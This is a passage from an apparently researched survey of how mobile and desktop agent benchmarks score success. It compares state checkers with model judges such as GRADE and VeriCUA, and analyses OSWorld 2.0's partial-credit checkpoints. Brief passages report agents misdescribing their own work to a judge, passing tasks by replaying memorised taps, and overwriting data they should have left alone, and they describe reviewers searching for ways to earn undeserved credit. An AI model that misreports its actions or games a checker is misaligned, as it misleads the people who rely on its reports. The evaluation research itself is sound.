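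Another AndroidWorld task checks part of a drawing's content. The agent opens a small web page, draws with three given colours and submits the result. The page inspects the picture and, if it passes, displays "Success!", which AndroidWorld reads from the screen. This check is much easier to program than one that recognises any reasonable drawing of a house, but Midscene still had to thicken the lines to keep the colours stable in the finished image.

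Exact checks can also be too strict. Two software engineers attempted the AndroidWorld tasks once each and scored 80%. Most of their errors were misinterpretations or small slips, such as entering the wrong file extension. A wrong extension is a mistake if the user specified the name, but it is less serious than failing to write the note, and both get the same score.

### Why the apps need no login

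These checks work only if the data is on the phone. An app with a login usually keeps its main records on a company's server, where adb cannot read them and the initialisation code cannot reset them. Rawles and colleagues therefore chose apps that need no account and store their data locally.

A program can read an app's database without having the app's source code, which Rawles and colleagues count as an advantage of their method. They still took their third-party apps from F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, because this allowed them to distribute a fixed version of each one. An update could rearrange an app's database and break the check.

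These requirements exclude much of what people do on their phones, including most online shopping and workplace messaging. Benchmarks that use commercial apps often have a model judge success from screenshots instead.

Rawles and colleagues found that AndroidWorld's apps often had less polished interfaces and fewer shortcuts than commercial apps, so they are not necessarily easier to use. In one test, the app had no button for deleting all the notes at once, but their agent kept searching for one instead of deleting the notes one by one.

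### MobileWorld's longer tasks and private servers

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought some of the missing kinds of app into a state-checked benchmark by hosting its own servers. It uses open-source equivalents of commercial services, such as Mattermost in place of the workplace messenger Slack and Mastodon in place of X. Each service runs in a sealed software container along with the emulated phone, so an app can have accounts and a server while the checker can still read the server's database.

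MobileWorld was released in December 2025, when the best agents were already scoring above 90% on AndroidWorld. It has 201 tasks across 20 apps, and 62.2% of the tasks need more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 averaged 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. It completed 51.7% of the tasks, the best result in the original tests.

MobileWorld uses four kinds of check:

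- **Server databases (95 tasks).** If the user wants to reply to a Mastodon post about moussaka, the checker fetches the reply from the server and compares its text.
- **Storage on the phone (74 tasks).** For a weekend alarm at 8:25 with a particular ringtone, the checker reads the clock app's data through adb, much as AndroidWorld would.
- **The agent's answer (22 tasks).** The checker compares a reply, such as a driving distance in kilometres, with a stored answer.
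- **Reports from the app (10 tasks).** For a shopping task, the team added code to the app that records changes to the basket in a file. This resembles AndroidEnv's method, and it requires control of the source code.

The score is always 0 or 1. An agent that handles two apps correctly but makes a mistake in the third scores 0, whereas AndroidWorld's combined tasks would give it partial credit.

In 45 of the tasks, the instruction leaves out something the agent needs. For example, the user wants to email "Kevin", but Kevin's address is not on the phone. The task's writers removed the address from a complete instruction and made sure that the agent couldn't find it anywhere else. The agent has to request it with an extra action, `ask_user`. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the original tests, plays the user. Its prompt contains the missing address and an instruction to refuse questions unrelated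 to the task.

The final state can show whether the email went to the right address, but not how many questions the agent asked on the way. Kong and colleagues therefore calculate a separate measure from the trajectory, called user interaction quality (UIQ). For each of the 45 tasks, the agent earns

q = s / c

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is the number of questions it asked. If it asked none, q is 0. An agent that succeeds after one question earns 1, and one that needs two questions earns 0.5. The overall score is

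UIQ = (sum of q over the 45 tasks) / (45 + n)

where n is the number of other tasks in which the agent asked a question it did not need. The GPT-5 agent completed 62.2% of the 45 tasks but had a UIQ of only 0.40, which means that it lost credit for extra or unnecessary questions.

Another 40 tasks combine the phone with outside tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. An agent might use a GitHub tool to fetch a project's description and then post a summary in Mattermost. Kong and colleagues describe their evaluation as fully deterministic, which is true of the checks. However, the simulated user may phrase an answer differently each time, and some tools return live information, such as share prices.

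MobileWorld also drops AndroidWorld's random variation. Each task starts from one saved snapshot of the phone, with the same contacts, emails and files. This makes the tasks easier to validate than AndroidWorld's, which have too many versions to try by hand. A person attempted each MobileWorld task up to five times, and the team revised any task that the checker never passed. One success shows that the task is possible from that snapshot and that the checker accepts at least one correct result, but not that it rejects incorrect ones. With a fixed start, however, an agent may succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of taps, as D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated on MobileWorld.

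## Judging success from screenshots

Most commercial apps keep their main records on company servers, where a state checker can't read them. The apps may also not give other programs a complete list of the elements on the screen. For tasks in such apps, a judge has to rely on what the phone displayed during the attempt. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 94 commercial apps, including the video editor CapCut and the social network rednote.

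A person can judge success by looking through the screenshots, but this is slow when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks and a dozen agents to test. Many benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language or vision-language model that receives the instruction and some record of the attempt and decides whether the agent completed the task.

### Which cases more screenshots resolve

The record can take three forms:

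- The final screenshot shows the screen when the agent stopped.
- Selected screenshots are a sample from the attempt, such as the last five, or the ones a model picks out as relevant.
- The whole trajectory has a screenshot for every step, the agent's actions and often the reasoning it wrote along the way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to save a new contact, and the agent fills in the form correctly but never taps "Save". The final screenshot shows the right name and number, so a judge that checks only those details would pass the attempt. A judge given the whole trajectory can see that the agent never saved the contact.

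The opposite error can occur if the agent sends the right message to a busy group chat and newer messages push it out of view. The final screenshot then shows no trace of the completed task. A screenshot from just after the agent tapped "send" would show the message, but the last five screenshots might not include that one. Similarly, an agent might make a profile private on a settings page and then return to the profile, which looks the same as before, so the judge needs the screenshot of the settings page.

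A result that may have been there from the start is harder to judge. If the user wants milk in a shopping basket and an earlier attempt left some there, the final screenshot of the basket looks right whatever the agent did. The first screenshot may not help, because it often shows only the phone's home screen. The trajectory would show if the agent never tapped "Add". But if the agent tapped it and the tap failed, the judge would need a screenshot of the basket from before the tap.

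More screenshots don't help if the decisive fact never appeared on screen. *CUARewardBench* (Tencent Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) describes an agent that used GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 KB, as the user had asked. None of the screenshots showed the file size, so the judge could not confirm the result, though a file checker could have done so immediately.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested whether extra screenshots and stored data help in judging success. On recorded attempts, giving an ordinary judge more than the usual five final screenshots raised its accuracy on difficult cases but made only a modest difference overall. The paper also tested VeriCUA, an AI verifier that investigates an attempt in several steps, choosing what to inspect next. On live AndroidWorld attempts, VeriCUA reached a verdict more often when it could read files and databases as well as the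 interface, without accepting more failed attempts as successful. Stored data supported every additional correct decision.

VeriCUA also treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim to check. A screenshot taken before a tap shows what the agent was about to do, but not whether the tap worked.

### From matching screens to judging them

Earlier mobile benchmarks checked the screen with fixed rules. Mobile-Env and B-MoCA matched the screen against expected patterns of text or interface elements, while LlamaTouch compared the screens an agent reached with those that annotators had marked as essential to the task. Such rules take few resources to run and give repeatable results, but a redesigned page or a reworded confirmation can break them. Sui and colleagues consider them too fragile for commercial apps.

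A vision-language model can recognise that two different-looking screens show the same result. In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested four model judges on the work of a GPT-4 agent in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. One design gave the judge the agent's thoughts and actions along with the final screenshot, and another replaced the screenshot with a written description. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the four agreed with WebArena's own rules 80.6% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the rules are sometimes wrong, so a correct judgment could count as a disagreement.

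### AndroidDaily's guidelines and its judge

The May 2026 version of AndroidDaily has 350 tasks. Sui and colleagues chose the apps from download rankings and usage statistics, and gave more tasks to the apps people use most. Agents operate real phones with accounts already logged in. An attempt can last up to 60 steps or 40 minutes, and a person watches in case the phone malfunctions or the agent is about to do something irreversible.

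Some instructions are precise, such as ordering a luxury car from one place to another. Others are vague, such as playing something funny. To avoid leaving the judge to invent its own standard, the team wrote a guideline for each task with three kinds of condition:

- **Operational obligations** are what the agent must do or find, by whatever route.
- **Output quality** covers anything the agent produces, such as a summary or a recommendation.
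- **Negative constraints** are things the agent must not do, such as paying for an order the user only wanted to preview.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell them which of two delivery apps has the cheaper coffee and to add that coffee to the basket without ordering it. The obligations might be to find both prices and add the cheaper coffee. The quality condition might be that the agent reports both prices correctly, and the negative constraint might be that it doesn't place the order.

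The final screenshot would show only one app's basket, so a judge also needs the price from the other app. AndroidDaily's judge, GRADE (Guideline-grounded Reviewer for Automatic Diagnostic Evaluation), works through the whole trajectory:

1. At each step, a vision-language model examines the screenshot and the agent's action, and notes anything relevant to the instruction or guideline. In the coffee task, it would note each price when it appeared.
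2. GRADE adds the notes to a working memory. This holds the actions taken, the facts confirmed, the items selected, the comparisons made and anything blocking the task.
3. It filters out uninformative steps and compiles the rest into a bundle of evidence.
4. It checks the bundle separately against the obligations, the quality conditions and the negative constraints.
5. Explicit rules combine the three results into a pass or fail. An unresolved obstacle can force a fail even if the other obligations appear complete.

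GRADE also reports which conditions the agent missed. The best agent, built on Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of the tasks by GRADE's verdicts.

### What 87.37% agreement hides

To test GRADE, Sui and colleagues collected 879 attempts by the agents in their study. People labelled each one a success or a failure over three rounds of review. GRADE, using Gemini 3 Pro, matched the final labels on 768 attempts, or 87.37%.

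Most of the attempts were failures, however. A judge that failed all of them without looking would have agreed with people 75.8% of the time. The full counts are more informative:

| | People judged it a success | People judged it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE passed it | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE failed it | 25 | 580 |

GRADE gave 86 false successes and 25 false failures. Two standard measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes:

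precision = 188 / (188 + 86) = 68.6%

recall = 188 / (188 + 25) = 88.3%

Nearly a third of the attempts that GRADE passed were failures. The success rate was 31.2% by GRADE's verdicts and 24.2% by the human labels.

The size of this error depends on how good the agents are. If s is the true success rate, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of failures it passes, then

measured success rate = r × s + f × (1 − s)

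For GRADE, r is 0.883 and f is 86/666, or 0.129. If those values held for every agent, an agent that truly succeeded 20% of the time would score 28.0%, and one that succeeded 30% of the time would score 35.5%. The judge would inflate both scores and shrink the gap from 10 points to 7.5. Above a true success rate of about 52%, it would understate success, because it would reject more real successes than it passed failures.

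GRADE's results also depend heavily on which model it uses as the judge. With GPT-4o, GRADE marked 279 failed attempts as successes, and its agreement with people fell to 65.6%, lower than if it had marked every attempt as a failure. The same 879 attempts would have a success rate of 31.2% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 39.1% with Gemini 3 Flash and 53.4% with GPT-4o. AndroidDaily scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge. The published counts combine all the agents, so they don't show whether a Gemini judge is more lenient towards Gemini agents.

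People also find some of these attempts hard to judge. Sui and colleagues showed 100 visually ambiguous ones to five non-experts. Without the guidelines, each person agreed with the expert labels on 49% to 60% of them. With the guidelines, agreement rose to between 56% and 67%, mainly because people became less willing to accept attempts that looked right but missed a condition. GRADE scored 73% with the guidelines and 72% without them, higher than any of the five people.

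### VenusBench-Mobile's mix of checkers and judges

A benchmark may need a model judge even when it has full access to the phone. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks in 27 open-source apps and is built on AndroidWorld's software. State checkers score 59 of the tasks. The other 90 depend on the meaning of an answer or the content of a picture, so a model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, judges them.

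The model works from seven different prompts, which use three kinds of evidence:

| What the judge compares | Prompts | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's written answer and a reference answer | 3 | Explain how to extract files with ZipXtract |
| The final screenshot and a reference screenshot | 1 | Show the page for adding an expense |
| The final screenshot and the instruction | 3 | Circle the banana in a picture with a red pen |

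In the banana task, this judge can fail an agent that circled every fruit in the picture, whereas AndroidWorld's check for a new drawing looks only for a file with the right name. For written answers, the judge can accept "Expense" as the name of the app Pro Expense, which an exact text match would reject. Its prompt also includes an instruction to reject an answer that lists several apps in case one is right.

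The judges for explanations are more lenient. Under the prompt for describing an app's features, an answer can pass if it covers at least half of the features in the reference and invents none.

Gong and colleagues partly address the limits of a final screenshot by writing task instructions that keep the evidence visible at the end. In one drawing task, the agent must leave the canvas on the screen, and in a video task, it must not exit the player. A real user, however, might not care which screen the agent stops on. The team also gives examples of right and wrong results for each judge, which illustrate how the judge should behave but don't measure how often it behaves that way.

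### Judges tested against human labels

Lù and colleagues tested model judges on 1,302 attempts at web tasks, drawn from five benchmarks and four agents. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. When a second expert labelled one agent's attempts at WebArena, the two experts agreed on whether an attempt succeeded 89.3% of the time.

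None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and the final page's accessibility tree. Many errors came from judges trusting the agent. In one case, the user asked for the second item in the second row, and the agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the right one. A judge without a screenshot accepted the description. In another case, the agent put cereal in the basket without buying it, but the judge stated that the agent had bought it.

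The researchers also varied the inputs to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree, so the screenshot improved precision by less than four percentage points over relying on the agent's own account. Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%.

*CUARewardBench* is the closest desktop equivalent. It contains 272 OSWorld attempts by seven agent models. People judged each attempt by whether the final state matched the instruction and whether the agent had caused harmful side effects, and they marked 139 as successful. The researchers left out infeasible tasks, attempts of 25 steps or more, and tasks that nearly all or none of the agents completed. They then tested seven vision-language models as judges.

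The most precise single judge was GLM-4.5V with a strict prompt, which asked it to look for redundant steps and the first error as well as judge success. A more lenient prompt made the same model pass more real successes, but also more failures. The table compares these results with those from the other two studies:

| Study and type of task | Source of the verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
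| Lù and colleagues, web | GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Lù and colleagues, web | The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| *CUARewardBench*, desktop | GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| *CUARewardBench*, desktop | GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Sui and colleagues, phone | GRADE with Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6% | 88.3% |

These precision figures aren't directly comparable, because precision depends on the share of attempts that succeeded. About half of the attempts in *CUARewardBench* succeeded, compared with only 24% in AndroidDaily's test. If GRADE kept the same error rates on a set with *CUARewardBench*'s share of successes, its precision would be about 88%. By the same calculation, the strict GLM-4.5V judge's precision would fall to about 60% on a set like AndroidDaily's.

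*CUARewardBench* also examines 53 errors by the strict judge. Nineteen were reasoning errors, as when the judge correctly saw that the agent had changed a decimal separator but then reversed that conclusion. Another 16 were visual, such as failing to notice that an agent had struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters. Eight came from gaps in the judge's knowledge of the software. For instance, it accepted an agent that magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text, because it didn't recognize that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two. Only one error, on the GIMP file-size task, occurred because screenshots couldn't supply the necessary evidence. In this sample, the judge's use of the evidence caused far more errors than the limits of screenshots did.

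Combining judges can make their verdicts more reliable. A group of three that gave a verdict only when all three agreed reached 89.8% precision, and 93.3% of the attempts it marked as failures were real failures. But the published rates imply that it gave no verdict on 94 of the 272 attempts. This is acceptable for choosing training examples, where a developer can discard uncertain cases, but a benchmark has to score every attempt.

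Studies from 2026 report that more careful judges are more accurate, although even these judges make many errors on hard cases. Sun and colleagues tested judges on OSReward, a human-labelled collection covering four platforms. A judge that made one pass over the evidence was 82.2% accurate, and VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate. On the hard cases, their accuracy fell to 57.4% and 70.4%. A stronger underlying model raised VeriCUA's accuracy on these cases to 73.1% but slightly lowered the accuracy of another judge, which works from a checklist.

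Other studies correct for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often each side passes an attempt. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For GRADE, p_o is 0.874 and p_e is 0.597, so kappa is 0.69. *WindowsWorld* reports 0.83 for its judge's final verdicts on 100 tasks. That judge sometimes passed failures when another window hid the true state, and failed successes when the result had appeared only briefly.

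*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares three judges on two sets of attempts, using kappa to measure their agreement with human labels. The paper's own verifier scored 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, compared with 0.44 and 0.26 for WebJudge and 0.31 and 0.13 for WebVoyager, both earlier judges. Pairs of human annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on the second set, so the new verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a fairly low standard when annotators often disagree, and it doesn't mean the verifier is as accurate as a careful expert.

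### Whether judges or checkers err more

Two studies compared a model judge and rule-based programs with human labels on the same attempts, and they reached opposite results. Lù and colleagues found that the web benchmarks' rules were more precise than the model judge but missed 44% of real successes. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the same park. The GPT-4o judge had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 75.9%, compared with 67.1% for the rules.

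*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 desktop tasks, each with a program that checks success by reading the application's state. On 120 attempts, these programs agreed with people on 113, while a model judging from screenshots agreed on 95, although both used the same checklist. The model could choose which screenshots to examine and ask for more, but it missed small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. It also struggled when the evidence had scrolled out of view in a terminal.

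The two studies tested different kinds of programs. Many of the web rules compare a written answer with a fixed text, although a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Wei and colleagues checked files and settings, where the correct result is usually more definite, and left out 17 tasks that needed visual judgment. They also debugged their programs first. Before the repairs, the programs' agreement with people was 85.2%, much closer to the judge's 79.2%. To find faults, the team compared the programs' verdicts with a model judge's on 450 simple tasks. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the programs and repaired 68 of them.

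The programs in that study were machine-generated, so its results don't directly measure the accuracy of OSWorld's or AndroidWorld's hand-written checkers. Other machine-generated checkers have done less well. Those in *SCALECUA* (2026) agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 attempts, and on 78.0% of those from OSWorld. Hand-written checkers make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found such mistakes in an audit of 150 recorded failures, and its model judges caught fewer of them without screenshots.

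On the evidence so far, a well-tested checker is the better choice when the result is in data it can read and has a definite correct form, and its verdict doesn't depend on the choice of model. A judge is better suited to free-form answers and pictures, and it is the only automatic option for most commercial apps. On web tasks, checkers tend to undercount successes and judges tend to overcount them. Experts found that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, while the GPT-4o judge put the figure at 64.1% and the rule-based checker put it at 30.8%.

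These errors can also change how agents rank. Experts ranked the GPT-4o agent above the Qwen2.5-VL agent on WebArena, by 42.3% to 33.3%, but both the judge and the rules reversed the order. In the *DigiData* study of phone agents, however, a GPT-4o judge ranked agents almost exactly as people did. A judge can make many errors and still rank agents well if those errors affect all the agents similarly.

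Some newer systems use both kinds of evidence. OSWorld 2.0 relies mainly on checkers and makes limited use of model judges, while VeriCUA checks each attempt against both screenshots and stored data. On live OSWorld attempts, an ordinary screenshot judge wrongly passed 27.9% of the failures, compared with 13.9% for VeriCUA. But VeriCUA reached no verdict on 22% of the attempts. Sun and colleagues counted those as failures, which left its recall at 71.3%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary judge.

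These OSWorld figures measure agreement with the benchmark's own checkers, not with people. If a checker wrongly rejects an attempt and VeriCUA correctly passes it, the comparison counts VeriCUA as wrong. Sun and colleagues gave suspected labelling errors from recorded attempts to another model, without telling it which verdict was VeriCUA's. It agreed with VeriCUA 63% of the time. Because the arbiter was also a model judge, this result is a reason for people to review those labels, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

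## Partial credit on long workflows

A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, whether a program or a model judges the result. The chance of passing falls with each added condition, as it does with each added step. Suppose one agent has an independent 70% chance of meeting each condition and another has a 50% chance. On tasks with 27 conditions, each would complete fewer than one in 10,000. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, both would almost certainly score zero, even though the first would meet about 70% of the conditions and the second about 50%.

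Pass-or-fail scoring can still work for tasks of moderate length. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2026) has 538 desktop tasks in programs such as the 3D modelling tool Blender, and the longest take more than 50 steps. Every task is scored 0 or 1 on the final state. The best agent completed 33.8% of the 386 standard tasks, which leaves plenty of room for stronger and weaker agents to get different scores. OSWorld 2.0 treats partial credit as necessary for its tasks, which are several times longer.

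### OSWorld 2.0's tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a successor to a benchmark that agents had nearly solved. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but a typical task in the original OSWorld took a person only about two minutes. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To estimate this, two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 2 to 5 hours, and the team combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

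In one task, the user wants to claim travel costs for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent has to read the employer's policy to find the right account codes, collect receipts from the user's email and check them against bank records. The claim also needs an employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. A new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before it submits the claim.

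The benchmark hosts its own copies of the email, banking and expenses websites in this task, as MobileWorld does for its phone apps. It has 31 such sites. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly to keep an agent that closes a tab from looking for the real service. The set-up software loads each site's starting data, and the checker reads the data again at the end. The agent can still search the open web.

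Ten tasks change while the agent is working. In one, an accountant wants a purchase-order form filled in according to a manager's rules, which are in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager raises the budget limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. An agent that read the rules only once could fill in the form incorrectly because it followed the old ones.

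Some tasks can't be completed safely from the information on the computer. In a visa application, for example, a bank certificate shows $12,000 when the applicant needs $18,000. As in MobileWorld, the agent can ask a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user here, and human reviewers found all its replies reasonable in tests with 20 situations for each of 20 tasks.

### Checkpoints

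A checkpoint is one condition on the result that the benchmark scores separately. In the travel claim, one checkpoint might be the correct employee number and another might be the correct amount for a hotel. Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The score for a task is

task score = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if checkpoint i passes and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights in each task add up to 1. The benchmark's partial score is the average task score, while binary completion is the share of tasks that score exactly 1.

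Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's lead authors, said at a Snorkel AI reading group in September 2026 that the checkpoint weights reflect importance and difficulty. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while handling the fact the whole task depends on would earn much more. Epoch AI describes the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied, which is exact only if the weights are equal.

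The checker applies all the checkpoints to the final state, and Yuan confirmed that the scoring doesn't enforce an order among them. An agent can therefore earn credit for a later part of the work after getting an earlier part wrong. In practice, some checkpoints depend on others, since an agent can't calculate a correct total without first finding the right numbers.

Programs check most of the conditions. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any one task's score. They assess things such as whether an email suits its context or an edited image meets the user's requirements, and they answer a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion. XLANG Lab compared the judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human labels on 60 states from 20 tasks, and the two agreed on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints. AndroidDaily's judge agreed with people less often,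 but it had to answer broader questions about whole attempts.

Even rare judging errors can affect binary completion. If a correctly completed task has three judged checkpoints, and the judge has an independent 1.5% chance of getting each one wrong, the task would have a 4.4% chance of being marked incomplete. The same errors would barely change the partial score.

### Checks before release

The team tested each task in three stages. A coding agent wrote tests for the checker, including tests of the expected solutions. Two people then completed the task independently and reviewed its instruction, checkpoints and weights. Finally, several leading agents attempted it, and the team searched their trajectories for solutions that the task's creators hadn't expected.

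Reviewers looked for ways to earn undeserved credit. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. Reviewers also looked for correct work that would lose credit, perhaps because of a harmless difference in formatting. The team then adjusted the checker, made the instruction more precise or removed the task.

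At least one fault remained in the checker. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 detected the missing $6,000, obtained a new certificate and submitted the application, but still lost some credit. XLANG Lab attributes the loss to how the checker standardised values before comparing them.

There may be more faults of this kind. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled four agents' attempts and people verified the labels. For each agent, between 31% and 43% of attempts were labelled as having a possible mismatch between the intended state and the state the scoring software recorded. These percentages are not error rates, because the label also covers expired logins and unexpected resets, but they are high enough to justify a closer look at the individual checkpoints.

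### Results with a limit of 500 steps

The agents worked from screenshots, with up to 500 steps per task. Most ran at their highest reasoning setting. Some could perform several actions in one step, which makes the step limit less restrictive:

| Agent | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Average steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
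| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $4 |

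Later models have done much better, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 44.3% completion on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

A higher completion rate doesn't always come with a higher partial score. When Opus 4.7 could take several actions per step, its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score stayed at about 49%. GPT-5.5 had almost the same partial score and completed fewer tasks. These gaps amount to only about five tasks, so they may partly reflect chance.

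When an agent gets more steps, partial credit can show progress that the completion rate misses. With one action per step, raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps increased Opus 4.7's completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%, a difference of one task, but its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%.

GPT-5.5 levelled off much earlier. It completed 13.0% of the tasks at each of the 150-, 300- and 500-step limits, and its partial score rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. The limit seldom mattered because GPT-5.5 usually stopped on its own. Only one of its 108 attempts was labelled as running short of steps or time, compared with 26 of Opus 4.7's.

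XLANG Lab also divided the tasks by the time a person would need. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of the 17 above 163 minutes. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of the longest tasks. Binary completion therefore can't rank these four agents on them, although the agents still earned partial credit.

The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for agents. Agents averaged below 30% partial credit on 44% of the tasks that a person could finish within half an hour. One hotel booking task requires the agent to close a moving pop-up, but the button has moved by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and chosen where to click.

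### Why the agents failed

The agents could generally click the right controls and write working code, but their main difficulty was keeping track of the whole task. They forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Yuan said agents often pass a difficult checkpoint and fail a simple one because they have forgotten a number they read hundreds of steps earlier.

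The agents also did little to find and correct their mistakes, with recovery and repair taking up less than 7% of their activity. In the travel claim, one agent read the account codes and checked the bank charges but submitted the claim without catching errors in the details.

Agents failed in other ways on specialised work. In one task, the agent had to build a 3D model of a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps, it had a plausible bracket with mostly correct holes and overall dimensions. But the diameter of the main cylinder and other features were wrong, and the attempt scored 0.35.

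Agents can fail the same task for different reasons. GPT-5.5 tried to complete the purchase-order form by editing the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and preserved the row, but it missed a late approval for one purchase. Failed checkpoints can show which parts of the form are wrong, but someone has to read the trajectory to find out why.

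An agent that failed a task with mid-task messages might have made a fatal mistake before the first message arrived, so XLANG Lab did not assume that the messages caused the failure. The team labelled attempts by whether the agent handled the particular difficulty, failed because of it or never properly faced it. In this analysis, agents were weakest at finding unstated information, tracking many items, resolving contradictions and adapting to changes.

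### What the two scores imply together

Claude Opus 4.8's two scores also contain some information about how its failures were distributed. Suppose that every task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and that the agent passes each one independently with probability p. It completes a task with probability p²⁷. To complete 20.6% of tasks, it would need

p = 0.206^(1/27) ≈ 0.943

Such an agent would have a partial score of about 94%, the share of checkpoints it passed. Opus 4.8's partial score was only 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed about one task in 11 million.

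The gap suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks, with the agent getting everything right in some and a great deal wrong in others. GPT-5.5's results fit this pattern. Its average score was close to 50%, but it completed 14 tasks and scored zero on about 19% of all tasks. Either result would be extremely unlikely if passing one checkpoint were independent of passing the others.

The average score on unfinished tasks can also be calculated without assuming independence. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 percentage points to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. The remaining 34.2 points come from the other 79.4% of tasks, so the agent averaged 43% on them. GPT-5.5 averaged 42% on the tasks it didn't complete. Most of Opus 4.8's lead in partial score therefore came from finishing more tasks.

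The 94% estimate ignores differences in the number and weight of checkpoints, and it assumes that checkpoints pass or fail independently. Unequal weights alone probably don't explain the gap, because the 6% of checkpoints that failed would have to carry about 45% of the credit. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because an agent that misses the message about the new hardware budget may get several rows of the purchase-order form wrong.

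Clustering could come from such links between checkpoints, or simply from some tasks being harder than others. Stanford's AIMS lab has published an analysis that supports the second explanation. It uses a Rasch model, which estimates the chance of a pass as

P(pass) = σ(θ − z + c)

where θ is the agent's ability, z is the task's difficulty, c adjusts for the test conditions, and σ converts the total into a probability. The lab fitted the model to 80% of 1,835 pass-or-fail results and tested it on the rest. Given one pass and one failure at random, the model would rate the pass as more likely about 94% of the time.

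Task difficulty therefore seems to matter a great deal. The test was fairly easy, though, because the same agents and tasks appeared in both parts of the data. The results also cover only whole tasks, so they can't show whether failures within a task are linked.

### ChainWorld's combinations of short tasks

A benchmark can also create long tasks by joining short ones. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma et al., 2026) combines tasks from the original OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks. It reuses the original checkers, so it needed no new ones.

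Some tasks can't be chained together because one might close a program that the next one needs, or overwrite a file that its checker will read. Software searched for compatible sequences, and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether one person could plausibly request all the tasks in each chain, rejecting only nine of 389 candidates. Opus also rated how natural the requests seemed on a five-point scale. The final chains averaged 3.4, compared with 4.5 for a separate set of long desktop requests written by people.

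Siu and colleagues tested each chain in two ways. In the single-turn version, the agent received all the tasks at once. In the multi-turn version, it received them one at a time on the same desktop. Both allowed 75 steps per task in total, although only a single-turn agent could spend more of them on a difficult task:

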